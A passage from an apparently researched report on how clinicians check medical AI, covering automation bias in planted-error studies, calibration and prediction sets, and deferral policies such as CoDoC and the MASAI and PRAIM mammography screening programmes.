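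The ratings for the "highly sensitive" groups are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may therefore have rated how often treated patients got better, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. That would explain why they thought a useless drug worked, but not why they rated it about 20 points higher for one label than for the other, since the recovery rates were the same.

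Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been reasonable to rely on the AI. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and nobody had told them that the AI was experimental. But Vinas and colleagues are right that the recoveries should have made the physicians doubt the labels. An inexperienced reviewer of rare-disease diagnoses is in a similar position but has much less evidence.

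### Drafts that are ready to send

In those experiments, clinicians had to give their own answer, but when an AI drafts the text, the clinician can approve it without forming an opinion. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians, who reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a drug name, one gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccines, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

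PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the flawed AI drafts they reviewed. At least 13 missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Depending on the error, between 35% and 45% of physicians sent the flawed draft unchanged. Others edited it but left the error in, so a record of edits doesn't show that anyone checked the medical content. Only five noticed the problem with the reply in the child's case, though any primary care physician should know the condition.

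Omissions leave no wrong sentence to find, but Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that Biro's physicians caught them about as often as factual errors. Language models that checked clinical notes were much worse at detecting omissions than additions or alterations, so a second model may not make up for a physician's inattention.

Physicians seem warier in real use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the AI's drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. They may have avoided some of the AI's errors by writing their own replies. The pilots don't show how many errors remained in the drafts clinicians used.

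### Experience and distrust

Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so the difference in their unaided ability showed only when the suggestions were wrong.

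Specialists can also be sceptical of AI in their own field. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) cites a study by Küper and colleagues of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on the AI, and even less when it was wrong. The paper's own participants were mostly nurses judging short primary care cases. On average, they trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones, but they still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

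Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence. Agreement between two opinions based on the same scan is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

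Clinicians can classify an image correctly and still follow an incorrect AI estimate when deciding how to manage the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents assessed breast images alongside incorrect AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to match the AI's estimate. Measuring only their classifications would have understated the AI's influence.

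Estimates of automation bias also depend on how it is defined. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, put its frequency at about 7% when counting only errors that people would have been unlikely to make without the system. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though there may have been too few to detect a change. It did seem to make them more severe.

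The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

### From planted errors to ordinary practice

Researchers plant many errors because they would learn little from a few. If only 2% of the drafts in Biro's experiment had been wrong, the 20 physicians would have seen about seven flawed drafts in total. But average scores from these experiments don't apply to a system that is rarely wrong. In Qazi's trial, half of the advice was wrong and first-choice accuracy fell by 14 points. If 2% had been wrong and each error had lowered accuracy by the same amount, the drop would have been about 0.6 points.

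But each error might do more harm when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suspected that their physicians grew less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, even though more than one in five was flawed. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rare. So the planted-error experiments probably overestimate the total harm from a very accurate AI but underestimate the chance that a clinician will miss any one of its mistakes.

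Some medical AI errs about as often as these experiments assume. Fox and colleagues report at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the record. *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026) reports that 44% of British family doctors who used such tools said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, though about half of the users considered the errors minor. For rare diseases, more than a third of DeepRare's first answers were wrong. A planted error rate of 30% is therefore plausible for the cases where reviewers are least able to help.

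Written cases could bias the results in either direction. Participants can't examine a patient, order a test and wait for the result, or see the patient again later, any of which could expose a wrong diagnosis. But they have no other patients waiting and know that someone is studying them, which may make them more careful than usual. They also know that nobody will be hurt, which may make them less careful.

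Trials in real clinics have so far provided only indirect evidence on whether clinicians notice AI errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which physicians' notes showed no detectable sign that they had copied the chatbot's assessments. This is some evidence against wholesale copying. But the notes couldn't show whether a physician had adopted an assessment they would have reached anyway, and the comparison doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

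Trainees make up a large part of several samples, which may exaggerate how easily specialists would be misled. This matters less for rare diseases, because a specialist in one field may be a novice with a disease from another. Ames might have handled a false result more like the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment than the experienced ones.

### Is a wrong AI worse than a wrong colleague?

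Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply to such findings that bad advice from a human colleague misleads doctors too. In one experiment that supports this, radiologists and other physicians received diagnostic advice written by human experts, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made their diagnoses significantly worse whichever label it had. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but inaccurate advice still misled them. Vinas and colleagues had also seen false patient labels mislead lay people in an earlier version of their task, which did not present the labels as an AI's work.

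The harm in these experiments may therefore come from wrong advice in general and not from a particular tendency to trust machines. An AI's errors can still spread further than a colleague's, because a faulty program gives the same wrong answers in every clinic that uses it, while a colleague who misjudges heart murmurs misleads the few doctors who ask for an opinion.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the amount of scrutiny should depend on how well the AI performs relative to the physician. Planted-error experiments mostly show the harm from trusting an AI, but distrust can do more harm when the AI performs much better than the physician, as it did against the generalists on Microsoft's hard cases.

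The heart-sound experiment shows how hard it is to follow this advice without up-to-date information. Participants should have deferred more in the first block, when the AI alone was more accurate than they were with its help, and much less in the last, when it was always wrong. But they had only a validation score of 96%, which no longer reflected the AI's accuracy. A hospital that tracked that accuracy could have warned them.

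For common conditions, a hospital could in principle measure how well the AI and its own clinicians perform and use the results to decide how closely to check the AI, but rare diseases have too few cases for that.

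## Does showing the AI's confidence help clinicians decide when to overrule it?

Participants in the heart-sound experiment had the same figure, 96%, for every recording. Many systems can give each answer its own confidence score, as the amyloidosis algorithm did when it gave Busch's ECG a 98. A clinician could then accept the high-confidence answers and check the rest more carefully. That works only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong and clinicians respond sensibly to the difference.

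### Measuring calibration

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To check this, researchers group past answers by confidence and count how many in each group were right. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
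| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points |
| 95% | 500 | 435 | 87% | 8 points |

The average calibration error, usually called the expected calibration error, weights each gap by the share of answers in its group:

0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5 percentage points

This system is overconfident, because its accuracy is below its confidence in every row. The error alone doesn't show this, since it treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike.

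To help a reviewer choose which answers to overrule, a system needs both a low calibration error and discrimination, which means that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The system in the table is right 77% of the time. If it gave every answer a confidence of 77%, its calibration error would be zero, but the reviewer couldn't use confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out this problem. The usual measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The system in the table scores about 0.68, counting ties as half.

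Language models do somewhat better. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions, but the models' confidence in correct and incorrect answers still overlaps a lot. In one of its examples, withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also withholds more than half of the correct ones.

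### Four kinds of display

The simplest way to show the AI's confidence is as a percentage. If the percentage is calibrated, a clinician can compare it directly with the threshold for investigating a disease, which may be as low as 2%. But it reflects only the information the AI had. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a clinician with other relevant information can do worse by trusting the AI's probability over their own.

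A traffic-light display sorts confidence into categories such as low, medium and high. (The colours in Penda's AI Consult instead rate the clinician's record.) Categories are quick to read, but they don't show the underlying number. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) describes a language model trained to attach such labels to its diagnoses. Training reduced the share of answers that were both wrong and labelled high-confidence from 17.4% to 3.1%, partly because the model now gave the "high" label to only about one answer in six. Even those answers were right just 82.2% of the time, so a clinician who took "high" to mean nearly certain would be misled.

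A ranked list, like DeepRare's, puts the most likely diagnosis first, but the order alone doesn't show how much more likely it is than the second. A list that always has ten entries also looks the same whether the AI is nearly certain or close to guessing.

A prediction set is a list that grows when the AI is less certain. Its designers choose how often it should contain the right answer, say 90% of the time, and a method called conformal prediction works out what to include:

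1. Set aside some cases with known diagnoses that the AI did not train on, for example 99.
2. For each case, take the probability that the AI gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the AI thought the true diagnosis unlikely.
3. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and use the 90th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis that scores 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

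If the AI gives heart failure 50%, amyloidosis 25% and everything else less than 15%, the set contains heart failure and amyloidosis. If it gives heart failure 95%, the set contains only heart failure.

The method works because a new patient from the same population as the other 99 is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. The true diagnosis therefore has a 90% chance of falling within the threshold, even if the AI's probabilities are badly calibrated. The guarantee can fail when a hospital with different patients uses the AI.

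The 90% is also an average across patients. Hullman and colleagues complain that applied papers sometimes describe these sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, although the 90% does not apply to any particular patient's set. A set also doesn't show which of its diagnoses is most likely. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky, or to decide who should stay in hospital.

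### Calibrated overall, overconfident on rare diseases

Suppose an AI diagnoses 1,000 patients, each with 90% confidence, and is right about 900 of them. Twenty of the patients have rare diseases, and the AI is right about only ten of those.

| Patients | Answers | Right | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With common diseases | 980 | 890 | 90.8% |
| With rare diseases | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

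The overall calibration error is zero, yet the AI is overconfident by 40 points on rare diseases. Calculating the error separately for rare and common diseases before averaging would raise it to only 1.6 points, because rare diseases make up 2% of the answers. The clinician also may not know which group a case belongs to. If the AI has mistaken a rare disease for a common one, the screen shows a common diagnosis with 90% confidence.

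Checking calibration disease by disease would reveal the problem, but rare diseases have too few cases. It takes about 140 cases to estimate an accuracy near 90% to within five points. For a disease that affects one person in 190,000, that means finding every patient in a population of about 26 million. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) also notes that training the AI uses up most of the rare examples. Pooling all rare diseases gives a bigger sample, but the pooled figure can hide poor calibration on one disease, just as the overall figure did.

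Prediction sets have the same weakness. Ding and colleagues tested them on photographs of 1,081 plant species, a few common and most rare. Sets designed to contain the right species 90% of the time averaged only 1.57 names. But for 421 species, the set contained the right name less than half the time.

Calculating a separate threshold for each species fixed this, but the sets then averaged 780 names. With fewer than nine held-out examples of a species, the method can't find a threshold that guarantees 90%, so it has to include that species in every set. For a system covering thousands of rare diseases, most sets would be too long to be useful.

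Ding and colleagues found a better compromise by dividing the AI's probability for each species by how common the species was, which made it easier for rare ones to enter the set. The average set grew to 2.57 names, and the number of species with coverage below half fell to 180. The adjustment resembles Ada DX's "fit" list, which also ignores how common a disease is. Designers can also give extra weight to particular classes, as Ding and colleagues did for threatened plants. A hospital could do the same for treatable diseases. This would make the lists slightly longer but reduce dangerous omissions.

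*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a check that needs fewer patients. The researchers changed the test results that confirmed each disease to normal and reran the system to see how its confidence changed. Clinicians have reason to distrust confidence that stays high without the confirming results. A drop shows that the confidence depends on the evidence, but not that the system is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

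### How well language models' confidence tracks their accuracy

In the broadest recent test, *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Average calibration error |
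|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |

A model's accuracy was a poor guide to its calibration. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5, but its calibration error was about 50% larger. The average calibration error across models also varied by specialty, from 4.1 points for skin disease to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Some of that variation is probably noise, because 100 questions spread over several confidence levels will produce gaps by chance. Newer models have since replaced these six and may be better calibrated. Boie and colleagues did not group the questions by how rare the disease was.

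A model can have an acceptable calibration error even if its confidence scores are almost always high. *Performance of the Large Language Models* reports results from 237 questions in China's nursing licence examination. GPT-4o reported high confidence in 232 of its answers. Four of the other five were wrong, so low confidence was a good reason for doubt. But a reviewer who checked only those five would have missed 67 of the model's 71 errors.

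Confidence can also be measured from the probabilities a language model computes as it writes its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that these were better calibrated than stated confidence for every model tested, though only slightly for GPT-4o. Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used this method and found that o1, DeepSeek-R1 and other models were overconfident on clinical problems that called for flexible reasoning. These models are old now, but the result is a reason for caution with rare diseases, where a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

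### Trust and accuracy in experiments

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 72 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age and occupation. Participants made their own prediction, then chose whether to switch to the AI's. Half also saw the AI's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10". Those who saw it switched more often than the others when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and no more often when it was low. This is how a confidence display should affect people, but their final answers were no more accurate than the others'.

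Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shared errors, because cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the participants. Working alone, the participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The participants' own answers were no better than the AI's when its confidence was low, and they mostly agreed with it already when its confidence was high.

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, had more encouraging results with clinicians. They compared several ways of presenting an AI's output and found that showing a probability for each possible diagnosis worked better than showing similar images. With good AI support, clinicians were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone, and the least experienced gained most. But faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level, including experts, so showing probabilities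 doesn't protect clinicians when those probabilities are wrong.

Experiments on prediction sets have mostly tested lay people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared the sets with lists of exactly three answers on three tasks, such as naming the emotion in an online comment. Both displays contained the right answer about equally often, but people did better with the sets on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. The gain was largest when the set had only one answer, so the sets mainly helped people recognise when to accept the AI's answer. People with sets still did worse than the AI's first answer on two of the three tasks, including the emotion task, where the AI scored 67.2%.

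*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) is more relevant to unfamiliar diseases because some of its images were blurred or otherwise altered, unlike those the AI had trained on. The 600 participants chose from 1,000 labels. The table shows their accuracy on the hard altered images, grouped by the size of the prediction set.

| Display | Sets averaging 30 labels | Sets averaging 91 labels |
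|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| AI's first answer | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| AI's top ten | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

Seeing only the AI's first answer, even with a confidence score, made people less accurate than having no AI. The prediction sets avoided that harm and helped considerably where they were shorter. They contained the right label for about 90% of these images, but that rate cannot be assumed for a rare disease. A clinician is also unlikely to read through 91 diagnoses.

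In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022), participants trusted the AI more and found it more useful when it gave a prediction set instead of a single answer, but their accuracy was similar either way.

### Confidence in words

Language models usually express confidence in words, if at all. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. On a measure of how well right answers were separated from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, people's judgments scored about 0.59, while the model's internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the model's errors that its explanations did not convey.

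The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence made people's judgements of the model more accurate, but not their own answers, because most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better one. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

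### Recent studies with clinicians

The newer clinical studies provide more evidence about trust than about accuracy. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on MRI scans. When they could see where the AI was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Among the most junior physicians, trust rose from 2.8 to 3.7. Faster review is good if the display directs attention to the doubtful areas, but trust and speed would also rise if physicians had become less critical.

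Trust and behaviour can even move in opposite directions. In an experiment on diagnosing strep throat remotely, described in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, clinicians reported less trust in an AI that came with figures on its performance than in a familiar scoring checklist, but agreement with the AI went up. Because the AI was always right, the experiment couldn't show whether the figures would help clinicians catch a mistake.

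AI can also change how sure clinicians are of their own judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms with an AI's output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but their classification changed in only 9.7%. No group reread the images without AI, so a second look may explain some of the increase. If clinicians also become more confident in their wrong readings, those errors become harder to correct.

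### When low confidence is a reason to overrule

Low confidence from the AI justifies overruling it only if the clinician is more likely to be right. In the calibration table above, the AI's answers at 60% confidence were right 55% of the time. A clinician who would be right in only 35% of those cases should still prefer the AI's answer.

People don't always make that comparison. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI was about 76% accurate, but scored only 49.8% after seeing its answers. The more confident they had been in their own answer, the less likely they were to accept a conflicting one from the AI. Showing the AI's confidence can't correct this unless reviewers also have a realistic idea of how accurate they are themselves.

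Calibrated percentages and prediction sets that vary in length seem most likely to help reviewers choose which cases to question, because they change with the AI's uncertainty. However, the experiments have been more successful at getting people to accept the AI's good answers than at getting them to replace its bad ones. Traffic-light labels could also help if their categories match measured accuracy, but the evidence for them comes mainly from tests of verbal versions, such as "I am not sure", on lay people. A fixed-length list without scores doesn't show when a case is unusual, and a longer explanation mostly makes people more likely to accept the answer, whether it is right or wrong.

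When an AI has low confidence about a rare disease, the safest response is usually to get more information from another test or a specialist. If Busch's ECG score had been 60 instead of 98, imaging would still have been the way to settle the diagnosis.

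## Which cases should go to a human?

A hospital doesn't have to leave each clinician to decide when to question the AI. It can adopt a deferral policy, a rule that decides which cases the AI settles and which go to a human. In principle the best rule is simple. Let a be the AI's chance of being right on a particular case, h the human's chance, and c the cost of asking the human. All three use the same scale, so c = 0.05 means that 20 consultations cost as much as one wrong diagnosis. The case should go to the human when

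h − c > a

Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of being right and the human has an 80% chance. If asking the human carries a penalty of 0.05, the human is still worth asking, because 80% less the penalty is 75%. If the penalty is 0.15, that figure drops to 65%, and the AI should settle the case even though the human is more likely to be right. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's advice to match scrutiny to relative performance rests on the same comparison. Nobody knows these probabilities for an individual patient, and deferral methods differ mainly in how they estimate them.

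### From rejection to deferral

In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should hand one over to a person. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a handover, the machine should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers only when it is at least 80% likely to be right, which requires well-calibrated probabilities. Chow's rule is the general rule with h fixed at 1, which means assuming that whoever takes over will get the answer right. That assumption is reasonable for a smudged letter, which any clerk can probably read, but not for a disease the clinician has never seen.

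In learning to defer, a program learns which cases to hand to a human. *DeferredSeg* (2026), a paper on outlining structures in medical images, credits David Madras and colleagues with formulating the method for human experts. The program trains on past cases with both the true answer and the human's answer, so it can learn which kinds of cases that human tends to get right. It can then keep a case it is unsure about if the human would probably do worse.

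Such a program is difficult to train because the number of right answers changes in jumps. A small adjustment to the program usually changes no decision, so the count gives standard training methods no direction for improvement. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag replaced the count with a smooth measure that treats "ask the human" as another possible answer alongside the diagnoses. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this measure leads to the best deferral rule. Later work extended the approach to several experts with different strengths.

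The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and researchers have mostly tested these methods on simulated human answers. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used actual radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, each checked for 14 findings. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with the AI's help 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, scored the same as the AI alone. It did beat both the AI and the unaided radiologists on two larger sets of X-rays, but the researchers had simulated the AI's answers for those sets.

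A version with a third option, sending the case to a radiologist together with the AI's advice, reached 97.5% accuracy while sending 38% of readings to a human. The gain is surprisingly large for choosing among three readers who are each about 92% accurate, and 324 images is a small sample, so the result needs repeating elsewhere. The programs trained on Mozannar and Sontag's kind of measure also did worse than simpler ones.

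### How CoDoC sets its thresholds

Many hospitals buy an AI that they can't retrain. CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, works with such a system from the outside. For each past case it needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. It never sees the images. From these records it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each level of the score, and it puts thresholds where the lead changes hands. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

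| AI's score for disease | AI right | Clinicians right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 99% | 97% | AI |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 70% | 85% | Clinician |
| Above 0.6 | 92% | 88% | AI |

Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with the normal practice of two readers and an arbitrator on past mammograms from British screening. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems they tried. These results came from stored records, so no clinician read a case knowing that a program had judged it suitable for a human. Clinicians who do know may read such cases differently.

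*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar program for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the AI was better at recognising early scarring. By choosing between them, the program reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

### Why uncertainty alone is a poor guide

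Many simpler policies send a case to a human whenever the AI is unsure, which in effect goes back to Chow's assumption about the human. Suppose an AI is unsure about 150 patients, 100 with common diseases and 50 with rare ones, and asking the human costs nothing.

| Uncertain cases | Number | AI right | Human right | Effect of sending them to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common diseases | 100 | 70 (70%) | 80 (80%) | 10 more right |
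| Rare diseases | 50 | 30 (60%) | 15 (30%) | 15 fewer right |
| All | 150 | 100 | 95 | 5 fewer right |

The AI is less accurate on the rare diseases, so a policy based on its uncertainty is most likely to send those cases to the human, even though they are the ones the human is worst at. Sending the human only the common cases would give 110 right answers.

CoDoC's method would avoid the loss in this example but would also miss the gain. If the AI gave both groups similar scores, CoDoC would compare only overall accuracy on the uncertain cases, which is 67% for the AI and 63% for the human, and would leave all 150 to the AI. The outcome changes with a more realistic mix of 980 common and 20 rare cases, where sending all 1,000 to the human gains 98 right answers and loses six. Overall accuracy rises by more than nine percentage points, and a hospital would reasonably call the policy a success,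 but a patient with a rare disease would be half as likely to get a correct diagnosis.

*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* used real patients' records to test several rules for choosing which cases an AI should send to humans. The AI's task was to find other illnesses in the records. Learned deferral raised its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, from 0.70 to 0.82 by sending about half of the patients to humans. Choosing patients by the AI's uncertainty alone helped only slightly.

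A better rule would use the suspected disease as well as the AI's score. In the X-ray study, Sun and colleagues found that a program that knew only which finding was in question did as well as any other, and that adding the AI's output didn't improve it. Such a program is essentially a table of whom to ask about each finding. But someone has to fill in the table from past cases, and even for common chest findings the data were thin. The radiologists had read different sets of images, so Sun and colleagues had to treat up to ten of them as a single reader. For most rare diseases, no hospital has a record of how often its clinicians diagnose them correctly.

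The rule also has to rely on the suspected disease, so if the AI has mistaken amyloidosis for ordinary heart failure, the case counts as common. Amoei and colleagues suggest that rare, atypical or urgent presentations should trigger review. This would catch some of these patients, because a presentation may look odd before anyone has named the disease. In the example above, though, review would do harm unless the reviewer had a better than 60% chance of being right.

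### Sorting mammograms by risk in Sweden

Breast screening has the best evidence on deferral policies in use, because programmes read huge numbers of images in a standard way and later learn who had cancer. European screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, an AI in the Swedish MASAI trial gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

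The policy reduced the reading workload by 44%, and radiologists found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Those early results did not show whether screening had missed more of the dangerous cancers among women whose mammograms no longer had a second reader. The best test is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

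Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported that result for 105,915 women randomly assigned to the new policy or to standard double reading. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 cases) and 1.76 without (about 93). The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the policy as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and it passed narrowly. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

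The trial therefore showed that the policy saved nearly half the reading work without a large increase in missed cancers, but it didn't show that fewer cancers were missed. Screening with AI found many more cancers, yet interval cancers fell only slightly if at all, so many of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared within two years. Some would have appeared later, and some might never have caused trouble. The trial also can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks on the images. Every mammogram still had at least one human reader, so MASAI offers no direct evidence about cases that no human sees.

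An AI can also refer cases for extra human review. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) kept both radiologists and used the AI as an extra reader that could send a mammogram to arbitration after they had passed it as normal. This extra step found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women screened.

### Safety-net prompts in Germany

PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, combined a label for the least suspicious mammograms with an alarm for the most suspicious. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal and activated the alarm, called the "safety net", for about 1.5%. The radiologist saw the alarm only after judging the examination unsuspicious. It marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

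In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) recorded outcomes for the 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with AI software.

| Safety net | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Triggered | 3,959 |
| Shown to a radiologist | 2,233 |
| Accepted | 1,077 |
| Accepted, and the woman recalled for tests | 541 |
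| Accepted, and cancer confirmed | 204 |

Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 prompts, or 52%. Nobody yet knew how many of those rejections were right, because women who weren't recalled had no further tests. If only 5% of the rejected prompts marked a cancer, radiologists dismissed about 58 cancers that the software had marked. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine these cases after two to three years of follow-up. They write that screening would have missed the 204 confirmed cancers without the prompts, though the other radiologist could have caught some of them.

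Radiologists also judged some examinations suspicious that the software had tagged normal. They sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with fewer than three for the safety net. Having radiologists read the 154,891 examinations tagged normal was worthwhile only if finding a cancer justifies about 94 needless recalls, as well as the reading time.

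Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged mammograms. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The calculation assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining examinations as they did in the study. They might have done better, since removing the normal-tagged images would more than double the share with cancer, and radiologists tend to miss fewer cancers when cancers are more common. But no human would have been checking the normal-tagged mammograms if the software began to tag cancers as normal.

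The study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, but this result should be treated with more caution than MASAI's because the radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to their old viewer, which had more convenient tools, for the rest. That left more of the likely cancers in the comparison group. Before the researchers corrected for this, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive. Employees of Vara, which makes the software, took part in the study.

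A deferral policy depends on score thresholds, and thresholds that suit one screening service may not suit another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 stored British mammograms. When researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted enough that the researchers had to reset the thresholds. A hospital that installs a deferral policy unchanged could therefore send the wrong patients to a human.

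### Utah's prescribing pilots

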